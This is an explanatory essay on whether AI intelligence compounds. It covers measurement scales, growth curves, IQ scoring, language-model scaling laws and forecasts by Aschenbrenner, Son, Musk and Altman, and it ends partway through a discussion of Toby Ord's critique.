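# Does AI intelligence compound? Growth rates, scales of intelligence and comparisons with human minds

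## What it means for intelligence to compound

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly in recent years, and people often describe the improvement in terms of compound interest. Money compounds when each year's interest is a percentage of everything already in the account, so the balance grows by the same factor every year instead of by the same amount. The claim that AI intelligence compounds means that the capability of AI systems grows in this way. Some researchers and executives believe it does. Others think capability rises far more slowly than the resources developers spend on it, and still others doubt that intelligence is something that can grow by a factor at all. The dispute involves both computer science and psychology, as psychologists have tried for more than a century to measure human intelligence.

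In everyday speech, people usually express the idea as a multiple, saying that AI will soon be "ten times smarter". Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese technology group SoftBank, expects AI to be at least ten times smarter than humans within three to five years, according to HotHardware's *Softbank CEO Says AI That's 10,000X Smarter Than Humans Is Inevitable*. For such a claim to be true or false, there must be some quantity that a machine can have ten times as much of as a person. That quantity must also have a zero, a level at which none of it is present, because "ten times" compares distances from zero. Weight meets both conditions, but for intelligence it is far from clear what we would measure or what the zero would be.

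The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has said that about every seven months, AI becomes able to complete tasks that take twice as long as before (Fortune, 2025). Whether or not he is right about the pace, "twice" has a clear meaning here because durations have a zero point and we can measure them with a clock. Concluding that AI has also become twice as smart requires a further argument.

### Some terms

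An AI model is a program that uses a very large set of numbers, its parameters, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set these numbers by training the model rather than by hand. They start with more or less random values and repeatedly adjust them to make the outputs fit a large body of examples better. Training computation, or "compute", is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes.

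Algorithms also improve, so developers need fewer operations to reach a given result. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, which equals the computation older methods would have needed for the same result. If a developer performs ten times as many operations as last year, with an algorithm that needs a third as many for the same result, effective compute has grown thirtyfold. Growth this large is easier to count in orders of magnitude. Each is a factor of ten, so three make a factor of a thousand.

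A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as a few hundred mathematics problems, that researchers use to score models, usually by the percentage each model gets right.

### What numbers on a scale can mean

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether it is possible to measure human sensation, and its members argued for seven years without agreeing. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, traced the deadlock to the word "measurement", which covers several kinds of scale. In one kind, the numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts. The scales that matter for growth are ordinal, interval and ratio scales.

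An ordinal scale ranks things without measuring how far apart they are. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard, according to an essay on intelligence in the newsletter Notes from the Circus. The steps look equal because the ranks are evenly spaced whole numbers, but the differences in hardness are not equal.

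An interval scale has equal steps, so on the Celsius scale the rise from 30 to 60 degrees is twice the rise from 60 to 75. But zero Celsius is the freezing point of water, not an absence of heat. *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, therefore warns that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 140 and 86 degrees, a ratio of about 1.6. A ratio scale has both equal steps and a true zero. The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero. The two objects are at about 333 and 303 kelvins, so the hotter one's temperature is about 10 per cent higher.

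Stevens distinguished the scales by how far one can change the numbers without losing any information about the world.

| Scale | Example | Harmless changes to the numbers | Claim about AI that would make sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Mohs hardness | Any change that keeps the order | "Model B is better than model A" |
| Interval | Celsius | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | "The step from A to B was a bigger improvement than the step from B to C" |
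| Ratio | Kelvin | Multiply by a positive constant | "B is twice as good as A" |

The claim "ten times smarter" belongs in the bottom row. Most claims that AI is "speeding up" or "slowing down" belong in the middle row, because they compare the sizes of two steps, such as this year's progress and last year's.

### Four shapes of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Its formula is x(t) = a + bt, where t is time, a is the starting value and b is the amount added each year.

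A quantity compounds, or grows exponentially, when it is multiplied by the same factor in every period. If it starts at a and its yearly factor is r, then after t years it is x(t) = a·rᵗ. Its doubling time is constant, and each doubling adds as much as the entire previous total. Exponential growth can be slow, as in a savings account that earns 1 per cent a year.

Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve. It is almost exponential at first, then levels off below a ceiling. The quantity at time t is x(t) = K / (1 + c·e^(−kt)), where K is the ceiling, k sets the pace, c sets the starting point and e is a constant, about 2.718. Growth is fastest when the quantity reaches half the ceiling.

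Hyperbolic growth is faster than exponential growth and becomes infinite at a definite date, T. It follows the formula x(t) = C / (T − t), where C is a constant. Its growth rate is proportional to the square of the level already reached, rather than to the level itself as in exponential growth, so a quantity that has doubled grows four times as fast, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

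All four quantities in this table start at 1 and reach 2 in year 5. The logistic one has a ceiling of 10, and the hyperbolic one becomes infinite in year 10.

| Year | Linear: 1 + 0.2t | Exponential: 2^(t/5) | Logistic: 10 / (1 + 9·e^(−0.162t)) | Hyperbolic: 10 / (10 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 10.0 |
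| 10 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 | infinite |
| 15 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 5.6 | – |
| 20 | 5.0 | 16.0 | 7.4 | – |

The hyperbolic column doubles in five years, then in two and a half, then in one and a quarter, and so on, and these spans add up to exactly ten years. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic formula must stop fitting its subject before T. The exponential and logistic columns differ by less than 5 per cent in year 8, which is well within the error of most measurements, but by year 20 one is more than double the other. Early data that fit an exponential curve are therefore weak evidence of how growth will continue.

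The shape of a growth curve also depends on the type of scale used. Suppose that AI models score 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive years. On a ratio scale, which has a true zero, this is compounding. On an interval scale the zero is a convention, so a researcher could add 10 to every score and record 11, 12, 14 and 18. The yearly gains would still double, but the scores would no longer grow by a constant factor. On an ordinal scale only the order matters, so a researcher could replace each score with its base-2 logarithm. The scores would then be 0, 1, 2 and 3, a straight line for the same models. Researchers therefore cannot settle whether capability grows linearly or exponentially without a reason to think that equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability. To claim that capability multiplies, they also need a true zero.

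### The logistic function and log-odds

Besides describing growth over time, the S-shaped curve can give a model's chance of success at a task. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and researchers can apply it to the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. Item response theory, the family of statistical models behind several capability scores, works roughly this way.

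The inverse of the function converts a probability into log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A model that solves half of a set of problems has even odds, so its log-odds are 0. Log-odds of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to success rates of about 73, 88 and 95 per cent, so each equal step up from 0 adds fewer percentage points than the last.

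Measuring progress in percentage points or in log-odds can lead to different conclusions. A model whose success rate rises from 50 to 59 per cent and one whose rate rises from 90 to 99 per cent both gain nine points. In log-odds, the first gains about 0.36 and the second about 2.4, because the second model's failures drop from one in ten to one in a hundred. Someone who wants a program to land aircraft will care much more about the second gain, while someone who wants occasional good ideas and can throw the bad ones away may see little difference between the two gains.

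### How IQ scoring works

IQ, the intelligence quotient, is the best-known attempt to measure intelligence. Psychologists originally calculated it by dividing a child's mental age, the age at which children typically pass the same test items, by the child's actual age and multiplying by 100. A six-year-old who passed the items that twelve-year-olds typically pass had an IQ of 200. That score meant the child's mental age was twice their actual age, not that they were twice as intelligent as a typical six-year-old.

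Modern IQ tests score people by rank. The tester adds up the points, finds where the total falls among people of about the same age, and converts that position into a place on the normal distribution, or bell curve. By convention the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. A person who does better than about 84 per cent of the group is one standard deviation above the average and scores 115. Doing better than about 98 per cent earns 130. Roughly two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The even spacing of the points comes from the test designers' choice of a bell curve, since people's answers determine only the order in which they rank.

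IQ 200 is therefore not twice IQ 100. If psychologists had settled on an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score 1,167 and 500, a ratio of about 2.3. An IQ of 200 is 6.7 standard deviations above the average. On a bell curve, about one person in 76 billion would score that high, and 76 billion is several times the number of people alive. Pressman (2017) reported in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* that Son forecast computers with an IQ 1,000 times the average human's. That would be a score of 100,000, which does not correspond to a rank in any population.

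Stevens wrote that psychologists can usefully assess intelligence on ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales, without having to say what zero intelligence would be. He also accepted averaging such scores, though this is strictly illegitimate, because the results were often fruitful. That seems reasonable for comparing schoolchildren, but it doesn't justify multiplying the scores, which requires a meaningful zero.

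### Inputs, prices, scores and capability

Reports of AI's growth often mix up four different things. Growth in inputs is the easiest to establish, because chips, electricity, money and arithmetic operations are all measured on ratio scales. According to Bug's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*, a Croatian trade report, the total computing capacity of AI chips from the major designers has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. The estimate rests on company revenues, other financial disclosures and analysts' reports, and for designers other than Nvidia and Google the data begin only in 2024. Even so, the stock of chips is compounding in the strict sense. Its doubling time happens to match the one in Hinton's remark about task length, so it would be easy to mistake the two for a single fact about intelligence.

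Price is also measured on a ratio scale. If the price of having a model answer a set of questions to a given standard falls tenfold, a customer can buy ten times as many answers for the same money, but the answers are no better. Customers can sometimes get better answers by paying for many attempts and keeping the best, but how much better has to be determined by experiment.

A model that scores 40 per cent on a mathematics benchmark has solved twice as many problems as one that scores 20 per cent, but this does not show that it has twice the mathematical ability. A score of zero may only mean that the easiest problem was slightly too hard, and no score can exceed 100 per cent. A model's score could therefore rise slowly, then quickly, then level off, even if its ability rose at a steady rate.

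Most people want to know about capability, which can differ widely from benchmark scores. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark estimates of the length of task models can manage with figures from work inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact multiples deserve some caution, because Naam is a critic of forecasts of fast AI progress and real work differs from test problems in many ways, but a gap of that size is hard to attribute to noise.

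### Four views

Some hold that AI capability itself multiplies every year, so that "several times smarter" fairly describes the trend. In a passage quoted by Notes from the Circus, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposes instead that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources behind it, so that each equal gain takes a multiple of the resources the last one took. Others expect compounding to come from AI systems that improve AI systems. In an introduction to Naam's sceptical guest essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the host of the blog Noahpinion writes that many in the field believe this process will end in a "fast takeoff". Still others deny that intelligence is a single quantity, in which case it cannot have a growth rate.

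## The view that AI capability multiplies every year

People who believe that AI capability multiplies every year start from the growth of inputs such as chips. Models have clearly improved whenever developers trained them with much more computation. Developers are still increasing computation by large multiples, so, on this view, they must be multiplying capability too. The most careful case for this view is *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay in *Situational Awareness*, a series that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published online in 2024. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer, and he called it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do so by 2027.

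### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner counts the orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute between an older model and a newer one, and assumes that adding the same number again will bring a similar improvement. His yardstick is the step from OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, which could barely count to five, to its 2023 model GPT-4, which did better than most high-school students on standard exams. He attributes the improvement to more physical computation, more efficient algorithms and better use of models after training.

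Physical computation is the easiest to count. Aschenbrenner uses estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, that training took about 4 × 10²¹ operations for GPT-2 and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Over the preceding 15 years, the computation used to train leading models grew by about half an OOM a year, a factor of 3.2. Faster chips explain only part of this growth. Even in the best years of Moore's law, the long-running trend of improvement in computer chips, the gain was at most 1.5 OOMs a decade. Most of the rest came from companies spending more money and designing chips specifically for AI.

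Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much computation an old method and a new one need to reach the same result. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to test image recognition, the computation needed fell by about half an OOM a year between 2012 and 2021, or a factor of about 30,000 over the nine years. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with a wider margin of error.

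Aschenbrenner calls the third kind of gain "unhobbling". A developer can let a model work through a problem step by step before it answers, give it a web browser, or train it further on people's judgements of its answers. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared three versions of GPT-4 built on the same underlying model. On one set of tasks, the basic version had a success rate of 5 per cent, the version OpenAI released had 20 per cent, and a version with further training and better tools had nearly 40 per cent. The size of such a gain depends heavily on the measure. Step-by-step reasoning improved results on mathematics problems as much as a more than tenfold increase in effective compute, while human raters liked the answers of a small model trained on people's judgements as much as those of a model over 100 times its size without that training. Aschenbrenner therefore leaves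 unhobbling out of his sum, although he thinks its contribution is roughly as large as the others.

The remaining two rates are easy to combine. Half an OOM a year from computation and half from algorithms make one OOM, a tenfold increase in effective compute every year:

(10^0.5 × 10^0.5)⁴ = 10⁴ = 10,000 over four years.

Aschenbrenner's own best guess for the four years after GPT-4 was higher, at about 5 OOMs, or 100,000 times. He thought physical computation would very likely grow by another 2 OOMs by the end of 2027, and plausibly by close to 3, based on his analysis of how much companies would invest in computing clusters.

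| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Four years at the trend rates | Aschenbrenner's forecast to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical computation | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 OOMs | 4 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess 5 |

Four years of growth at the trend rates would be less than the lowest estimate for the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Aschenbrenner's prediction of a second step of the same size therefore depends on developers adding computation faster than the long-run trend. OpenAI did so between GPT-2 and GPT-3, when computation rose about 75-fold in a year, but he regards that as an unusual case in which the company went from a small experiment to using a whole data centre.

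He illustrates the factor of 100,000 by supposing that GPT-4 took three months to train. A leading laboratory in 2027 could then train an equally good model in a minute. The factor shows how much faster the laboratory could match GPT-4, but not how much better a model would be if the laboratory trained it for the full three months.

### How the inputs have grown since

The trade publication Bug reported that chip capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, or slightly more than half an OOM. At that rate, capacity would grow about 120-fold in four years, compared with 100-fold at Aschenbrenner's trend rate. His best guess of 3 OOMs of physical computation in four years would require faster growth, about 5.6-fold a year. The comparison is loose because the chip figure covers every AI chip, including those used to answer customers' questions, while he was estimating the largest single training run. A developer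 can make its largest run grow faster than total chip capacity by giving that run a bigger share of its chips, but not indefinitely.

Electricity may become a tighter limit. In January 2026 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that chip production was rising exponentially while electricity supply outside China was growing by a few per cent a year. According to the forum's transcript, he thought that before the end of the year manufacturers might be making more chips than anyone could power.

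Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to check from outside, because the leading laboratories have stopped publishing their gains, as Aschenbrenner acknowledged in 2024. He used prices instead, and estimated that the cost of getting about half the answers right on MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, fell nearly a thousandfold in under two years. His notes give a 20-fold fall followed by a 30-fold one, which makes 600-fold. This is also the cost of running a model, which can fall without training becoming cheaper. One set of published improvements cut the computation needed for training sixfold in small models, and another cut it threefold in a model the size of GPT-3 but by more in larger ones. A single annual rate for algorithms averages over differences like these, so it is less reliable than the rate for chips.

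Aschenbrenner does not expect either rate to last. He thinks a cluster costing between $100 billion and $1 trillion is close to the most that companies could afford, and that the gains from specialising chips for AI will mostly be used up by the end of the decade. Training text is also limited. Meta trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and a large public archive of the web holds about 30 trillion after the simplest duplicates are removed. He expects more than 10 OOMs of effective compute in the 2020s, then slower progress after the early 2030s, which he calls a "slow slog".

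### What Son and Musk have forecast

Some business leaders go further and apply the multiple to intelligence itself. Masayoshi Son of SoftBank did so at a trade fair in Barcelona on 27 February 2017, but reports of his figure differ. Pressman reported that he predicted computers with an IQ "equal to 1,000 times the average human" within 30 years. The Japan Times (2017) reported that one chip would have the equivalent of an IQ of 10,000, which is 100 times the average, and Fortune (2017) gave the same figure in a second article on the speech. Son probably gave the lower figure.

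Son's reasoning began with hardware. He expected that in 2018 the number of transistors in a processor would pass the number of neurons in a human brain, which he put at 30 billion. In 30 years a processor would have 30 times more, according to Total Telecom (2017), and computers would have an IQ of 10,000. If those figures are right, Son expected 30 times as many parts to produce 100 times the IQ, but he gave no reason for that ratio.

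Son returned to the subject at SoftBank's annual meeting on 21 June 2024, predicting that AI would be "one to 10 times smarter than humans" by 2030 and "10,000 times smarter" by 2035 (AI News, 2024). Reuters' *SoftBank CEO talks up artificial super intelligence ambitions* (2024) reports him telling shareholders that artificial super intelligence would exceed human capabilities by a factor of 10,000. AI would have to become four to six times smarter every year to get from the 2030 level to the 2035 level. Son still holds to the goal of superintelligence, though not necessarily to the multiple. In June 2026, aged 68, he told shareholders he would aim to achieve it in his seventies, according to Jiji Press' *Masayoshi Son Vows to Lead SoftBank Group for Another Decade*.

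Musk's forecasts have nearer dates. In an interview on 8 April 2024 he predicted AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025, provided that the supply of electricity and hardware kept up (The Irish Times, 2024). He reasoned that the computers dedicated to AI were increasing "at least by a factor of 10 every year" (quoted in DailyAI). In the same interview he also gave a looser estimate, "probably next year, within two years" (HeraldLIVE, 2024).

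Both dates have now passed. In September 2025 Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human as soon as 2026. At Davos in January 2026, weeks after his original deadline, he said this might happen by the end of the year and would happen in 2027 at the latest, according to the World Economic Forum transcript. By his own account, his forecast for 2025 had failed. In the 21 months between his first forecast and his latest, the expected date slipped by one to two years, so the milestone was hardly any closer.

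The rate of hardware growth he assumed was also too high, at least for chips as a whole. Tenfold growth a year would multiply capacity by 10,000 in four years, about 80 times as much as the measured rate would. The condition about electricity does not excuse the forecast either, because at Davos he said the power shortage was still to come. When he first made the forecast, Fortune (2024) warned that his predictions are often premature, especially those about products he is trying to sell.

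On 29 October 2024 Musk said that AI's improvement was hard to quantify, but added, "I certainly feel comfortable saying that it's getting 10 times better per year". New Atlas reported that he took this to mean 10,000 times better in four years, and perhaps 100,000. Earlier that year he had spoken of growth "as fast as 100 times per year", according to Quartz. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, objected that Musk never named a measure for the tenfold claim. He also asked whether o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, was 100 times better than GPT-4, and said that OpenAI's own data didn't show this. The objection about the missing measure is decisive. The comparison with o1 is weaker, because benchmark percentages can't show a hundredfold difference in ability even if one exists.

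Musk's figures of 10,000 and 100,000 also come out of Aschenbrenner's arithmetic, 10,000 at the trend rates and 100,000 at Aschenbrenner's best guess. But he was counting effective compute, while Musk was describing how much better AI would be.

### From more computation to more capability

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. The inputs to AI multiply every year.
2. When the inputs multiplied in the past, models became visibly more capable.
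3. Therefore capability multiplies every year.

There is good evidence for the first step, at least for the present decade, and anyone who has used both GPT-2 and GPT-4 will accept the second. But the conclusion does not follow, because the two steps show only that more input brings more capability, not how much more. Calculating the increase requires a rule for converting input into capability, and different rules give very different answers.

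Suppose that capability had a true zero, that today's model scored 100, and that effective compute grew tenfold a year.

| Conversion rule | Capability after one year | Capability after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional: ten times the input gives ten times the capability | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Doubling: ten times the input gives twice the capability | 200 | 1,600 |
| Adding: ten times the input gives 100 more points | 200 | 500 |

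Only the proportional rule turns a tenfold increase in inputs into "ten times smarter". Under the doubling rule, capability still compounds, but after four years it is 16 times as high instead of 10,000 times. Under the adding rule, it doesn't compound, even though the inputs grow just as fast. The doubling and adding rules give the same result after one year, so a reader could not distinguish them from a single comparison between two models.

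Musk himself has rejected the proportional rule. In September 2025 he said that the relationship between the size of the computer and the improvement in the model was logarithmic and that, "for argument's sake", ten times the computation would double the intelligence, taking an IQ of 100 to 200. According to the transcript in The Singju Post, he offered this only as a rough rule of thumb. "Logarithmic" suggests the adding rule and "double" suggests the doubling rule, and his example fits either. Neither rule is consistent with his claim of the year before. If ten times the computation doubles intelligence, making AI ten times better every year would take about 2,000 times more computation every year.

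The website TeslaMagz reports another of his estimates, that current models fall short by about two orders of magnitude in "intelligence density" per gigabyte of file size. The site infers that capability could rise a hundredfold on the same hardware. If developers could fit the same abilities into a file a hundredth of the size, they could store or run more copies for the same money, but inferring a hundredfold gain in ability would again require the proportional rule.

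Aschenbrenner is less clear about which rule he has in mind. He predicts that a similar number of OOMs (tenfold increases in effective compute) will bring a similar jump in quality, but he doesn't say whether jumps are the same size when they add the same amount or when they multiply by the same factor. His remark that AI is developing at about three times the pace of a child fits the adding rule better, since a child gets older by a fixed amount each year. If he means that rule, he is claiming that capability is growing unusually fast by equal steps, not that it multiplies. Each step takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, and developers are completing about one a year.

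He also argues that benchmark performance, like prediction error, follows clear trends with scale once one finds "the right log-log graph", a graph with a logarithmic scale on both axes. OpenAI found such a trend for coding problems across 6 OOMs of computation by tracking the average logarithm of the success rate. This is evidence that developers can predict performance from computation. But a researcher who tries several ways of scoring until the points line up has found a predictable score, which may not be proportional to capability.

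### Whether counting inputs beats expert doubt

A defender of this view can extrapolate from inputs without taking the multiples literally. They can argue that people who did this were less surprised by GPT-4 than people who looked for reasons why progress should stop, without believing that GPT-4 was 100,000 times as capable as GPT-2. On this account, "ten times a year" means that we should expect large improvements soon, and it is useful to the extent that such expectations prove accurate.

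MATH is the best example. When it was released in 2021, the best models solved about 5 per cent of the problems, while a computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40 per cent. By June 2022 the best score was about 50 per cent, well above the range professional forecasters had predicted in August 2021. Machine-learning researchers had been even more pessimistic than the forecasters. By 2024 the best models scored over 90 per cent. The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar mistake in January 2023, when he bet that no AI would get an A on his economics midterms by 2029. GPT-4 got one within about two months. Aschenbrenner cites both cases as evidence that "you should never bet against deep learning".

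They are good evidence against the doubters, but MATH supports counting OOMs less than he suggests. Its creators had also extrapolated from inputs. They concluded from how scores rose with model size that larger budgets alone would be an impractical route to strong mathematical reasoning, and that researchers would probably need new algorithms. Minerva, one of the models that reached 50 per cent, did so by answering each problem 64 times and taking the most common answer. In Aschenbrenner's terms that is unhobbling, the one kind of progress he leaves out of his sum. He can fairly reply that his method has always included it. But as long as he gives it no number, any unexpectedly large gain can be counted as unhobbling after the fact, which makes the method difficult to prove wrong.

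The jump in scores on the MATH benchmark does not show that capability multiplies every year either. The best score rose about tenfold in one year, faster than almost any forecast in this debate, but that brought it to 50 per cent. It could then at most double, because the maximum score is 100 per cent.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which gathers predictions from AI experts and from people with strong forecasting records, concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is stronger evidence than Aschenbrenner's list of sceptics who were wrong, because he chose his examples to make a point, while the institute did not select experts for their mistakes. The finding supports expecting more progress than the typical expert does.

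It does not show that people who count inputs forecast better, which would require scoring both groups on the same questions. Musk also based his forecast for 2025 on the growth of inputs, and it was too optimistic. The experts underestimated scores on fixed sets of problems, while Musk overestimated how soon AI would surpass every person. These errors can both occur if models improve faster on benchmarks than at the full range of things people do. The gap that Naam found between benchmark estimates and work inside AI companies is some evidence that they do.

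Aschenbrenner's main forecast is still open. He named a job that an AI system must be able to do in full by the end of 2027, which makes the forecast unusually easy to judge. If AI can do that job by then, he will have been right about the pace of progress, whichever conversion rule is correct.

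## The view that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources

People who think intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources accept the adding rule. They therefore expect every tenfold increase in resources to improve a model by the same amount, and progress to slow if resources stop multiplying. Their main evidence comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a language model's error from its size, training data and training computation.

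### How scaling laws work

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. It gives every possible token a probability, and researchers score it by its loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss would be about 3 if the model always gave that token a 5 per cent chance, and about 2 if it always gave it a 14 per cent chance.

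Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed a power law:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the training computation and C₀ is a constant. The formula assumes that the developer divides the computation optimally between model size and data. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a fall of 11 per cent. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation.

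The formula must fail eventually, because it lets the loss fall towards zero and nobody can predict text perfectly. A sentence that begins "My sister lives in" has many reasonable continuations. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of levelling off in their data but expected it, and guessed that it might come at a loss of about 1.7. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built the floor into the formula:

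L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of text itself. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is from its limited training data. After training more than 400 models, they concluded that developers should increase size and data in equal proportion, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra computation into size. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times as large trained with the same amount of computation.

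The published constants in the formula were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to 240 of the data points, which they recovered from a published graph. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the published constants less accurate. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and β = 0.3658.

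We can use these values to estimate how much Chinchilla would gain from more computation. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so ten times the computation is enough to train a model with about 3.16 times as many parameters on about 3.16 times as many tokens.

| Training computation | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 0.157 |
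| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.104 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.069 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.863 | 0.046 |
| 10,000 times | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.848 | 0.030 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by only 2.7 per cent (3.7 per cent with the original constants). Even unlimited computation and data would lower it by about 8 per cent. The lower rows are extrapolations, since the largest models used in the fit had about 16 billion parameters. The last row would need several times as much text as the large public web archive that Aschenbrenner describes. The floor has a standard error of 0.03, which is as large as the last row's entire excess over the floor.

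### From loss to intelligence

The loss above the floor, or excess loss, shrinks by about a third with each tenfold increase in computation. How much intelligence grows as a result depends on how we measure it. If we measure it by the fall in loss, each tenfold increase brings a smaller gain than the last (0.053, then 0.035, 0.023 and 0.015). If we use the logarithm of the excess loss, the gains are equal, which is the logarithmic view. If we use the reciprocal, so that halving the excess loss counts as doubling ability, ability grows by half with each tenfold increase, and would compound at 50 per cent a year if effective compute grew tenfold a year.

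The scaling laws are good evidence that models improve predictably, but all three readings fit them equally well. Kaplan and colleagues thought the distance from the floor might be a more meaningful measure than the loss, and that even a small decrease in it could significantly improve what a model can do. They compared the loss to an economy's total output, which grows smoothly without showing which technologies are behind the growth.

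### What researchers have found since

The form of the law has proved more stable than its constants. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) still fits the loss as a floor plus a power of computation. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies the formula to models that gradually refine many tokens at once instead of writing them one after another. The exponents are similar to Chinchilla's, but the floor is higher, and the best use of a given amount of computation requires 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still estimates that doubling a model's size or data cuts the loss by a few per cent.

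Developers now also use computation in ways that these laws don't cover. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. Developers can also let the finished model reason for longer before it answers. When OpenAI released o1, it published charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for high-school students. The philosopher Toby Ord reproduces them in *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025). Accuracy rises in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of training computation, and also with the logarithm of computation used for answering. Neither line can stay straight for long, because accuracy can't pass 100 per cent.

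*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, compares three successive OpenAI models, o1-preview, o1 and o3. On AIME and in Codeforces programming contests, each model was better than the last by about one standard deviation of human performance. OpenAI said that o3 took ten times as much computation as o1, and Redwood Research thinks the step from o1-preview to o1 was probably about as large. These results fit the adding rule, which predicts equal improvements from equal multiples of computation, but two steps by one company are weak evidence of a trend.

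OpenAI's charts also suggest that o3 improved on o1 by about as much as o1 would improve by writing three times as many tokens. A developer pays for training once, while longer answers cost more every time anyone uses the model.

### Altman's three observations

In his blog post *Three Observations*, Altman (2025) presents the logarithmic view as his first observation, alongside two claims about economics. By "resources" he chiefly means training computation, data and the computation used in answering. He adds that one can apparently spend "arbitrary amounts of money" and get predictable gains. The scaling laws support the claim that gains are predictable better than the claim that spending can be arbitrary, since researchers have tested them only over a limited range and the supply of text is finite.

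The second observation is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. Altman's example is the price per token, which dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. His rule would give only a 20- to 30-fold fall over that period. The price per token is only a rough guide to the cost of a given level of AI, though, because tokens from different models are not necessarily worth the same.

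His third observation is that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature", meaning that it grows faster than it would at any constant yearly percentage rate. He therefore sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future.

### Why logarithmic returns may be a weakness

Ord judges the same relationship less favourably. In computer science, a method that needs exponentially more resources for each equal gain usually counts as a bad one, because crude methods that try every possible solution scale this way. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much computation as the model before, and in most areas of life people would expect more than a noticeable improvement from such an increase.

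He makes the point with Kaplan and colleagues' formula, defining accuracy as 1 divided by the loss. The computation needed then grows with the 20th power of accuracy, so doubling accuracy takes a million times as much. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed by some factor each year, but they don't change the exponent.

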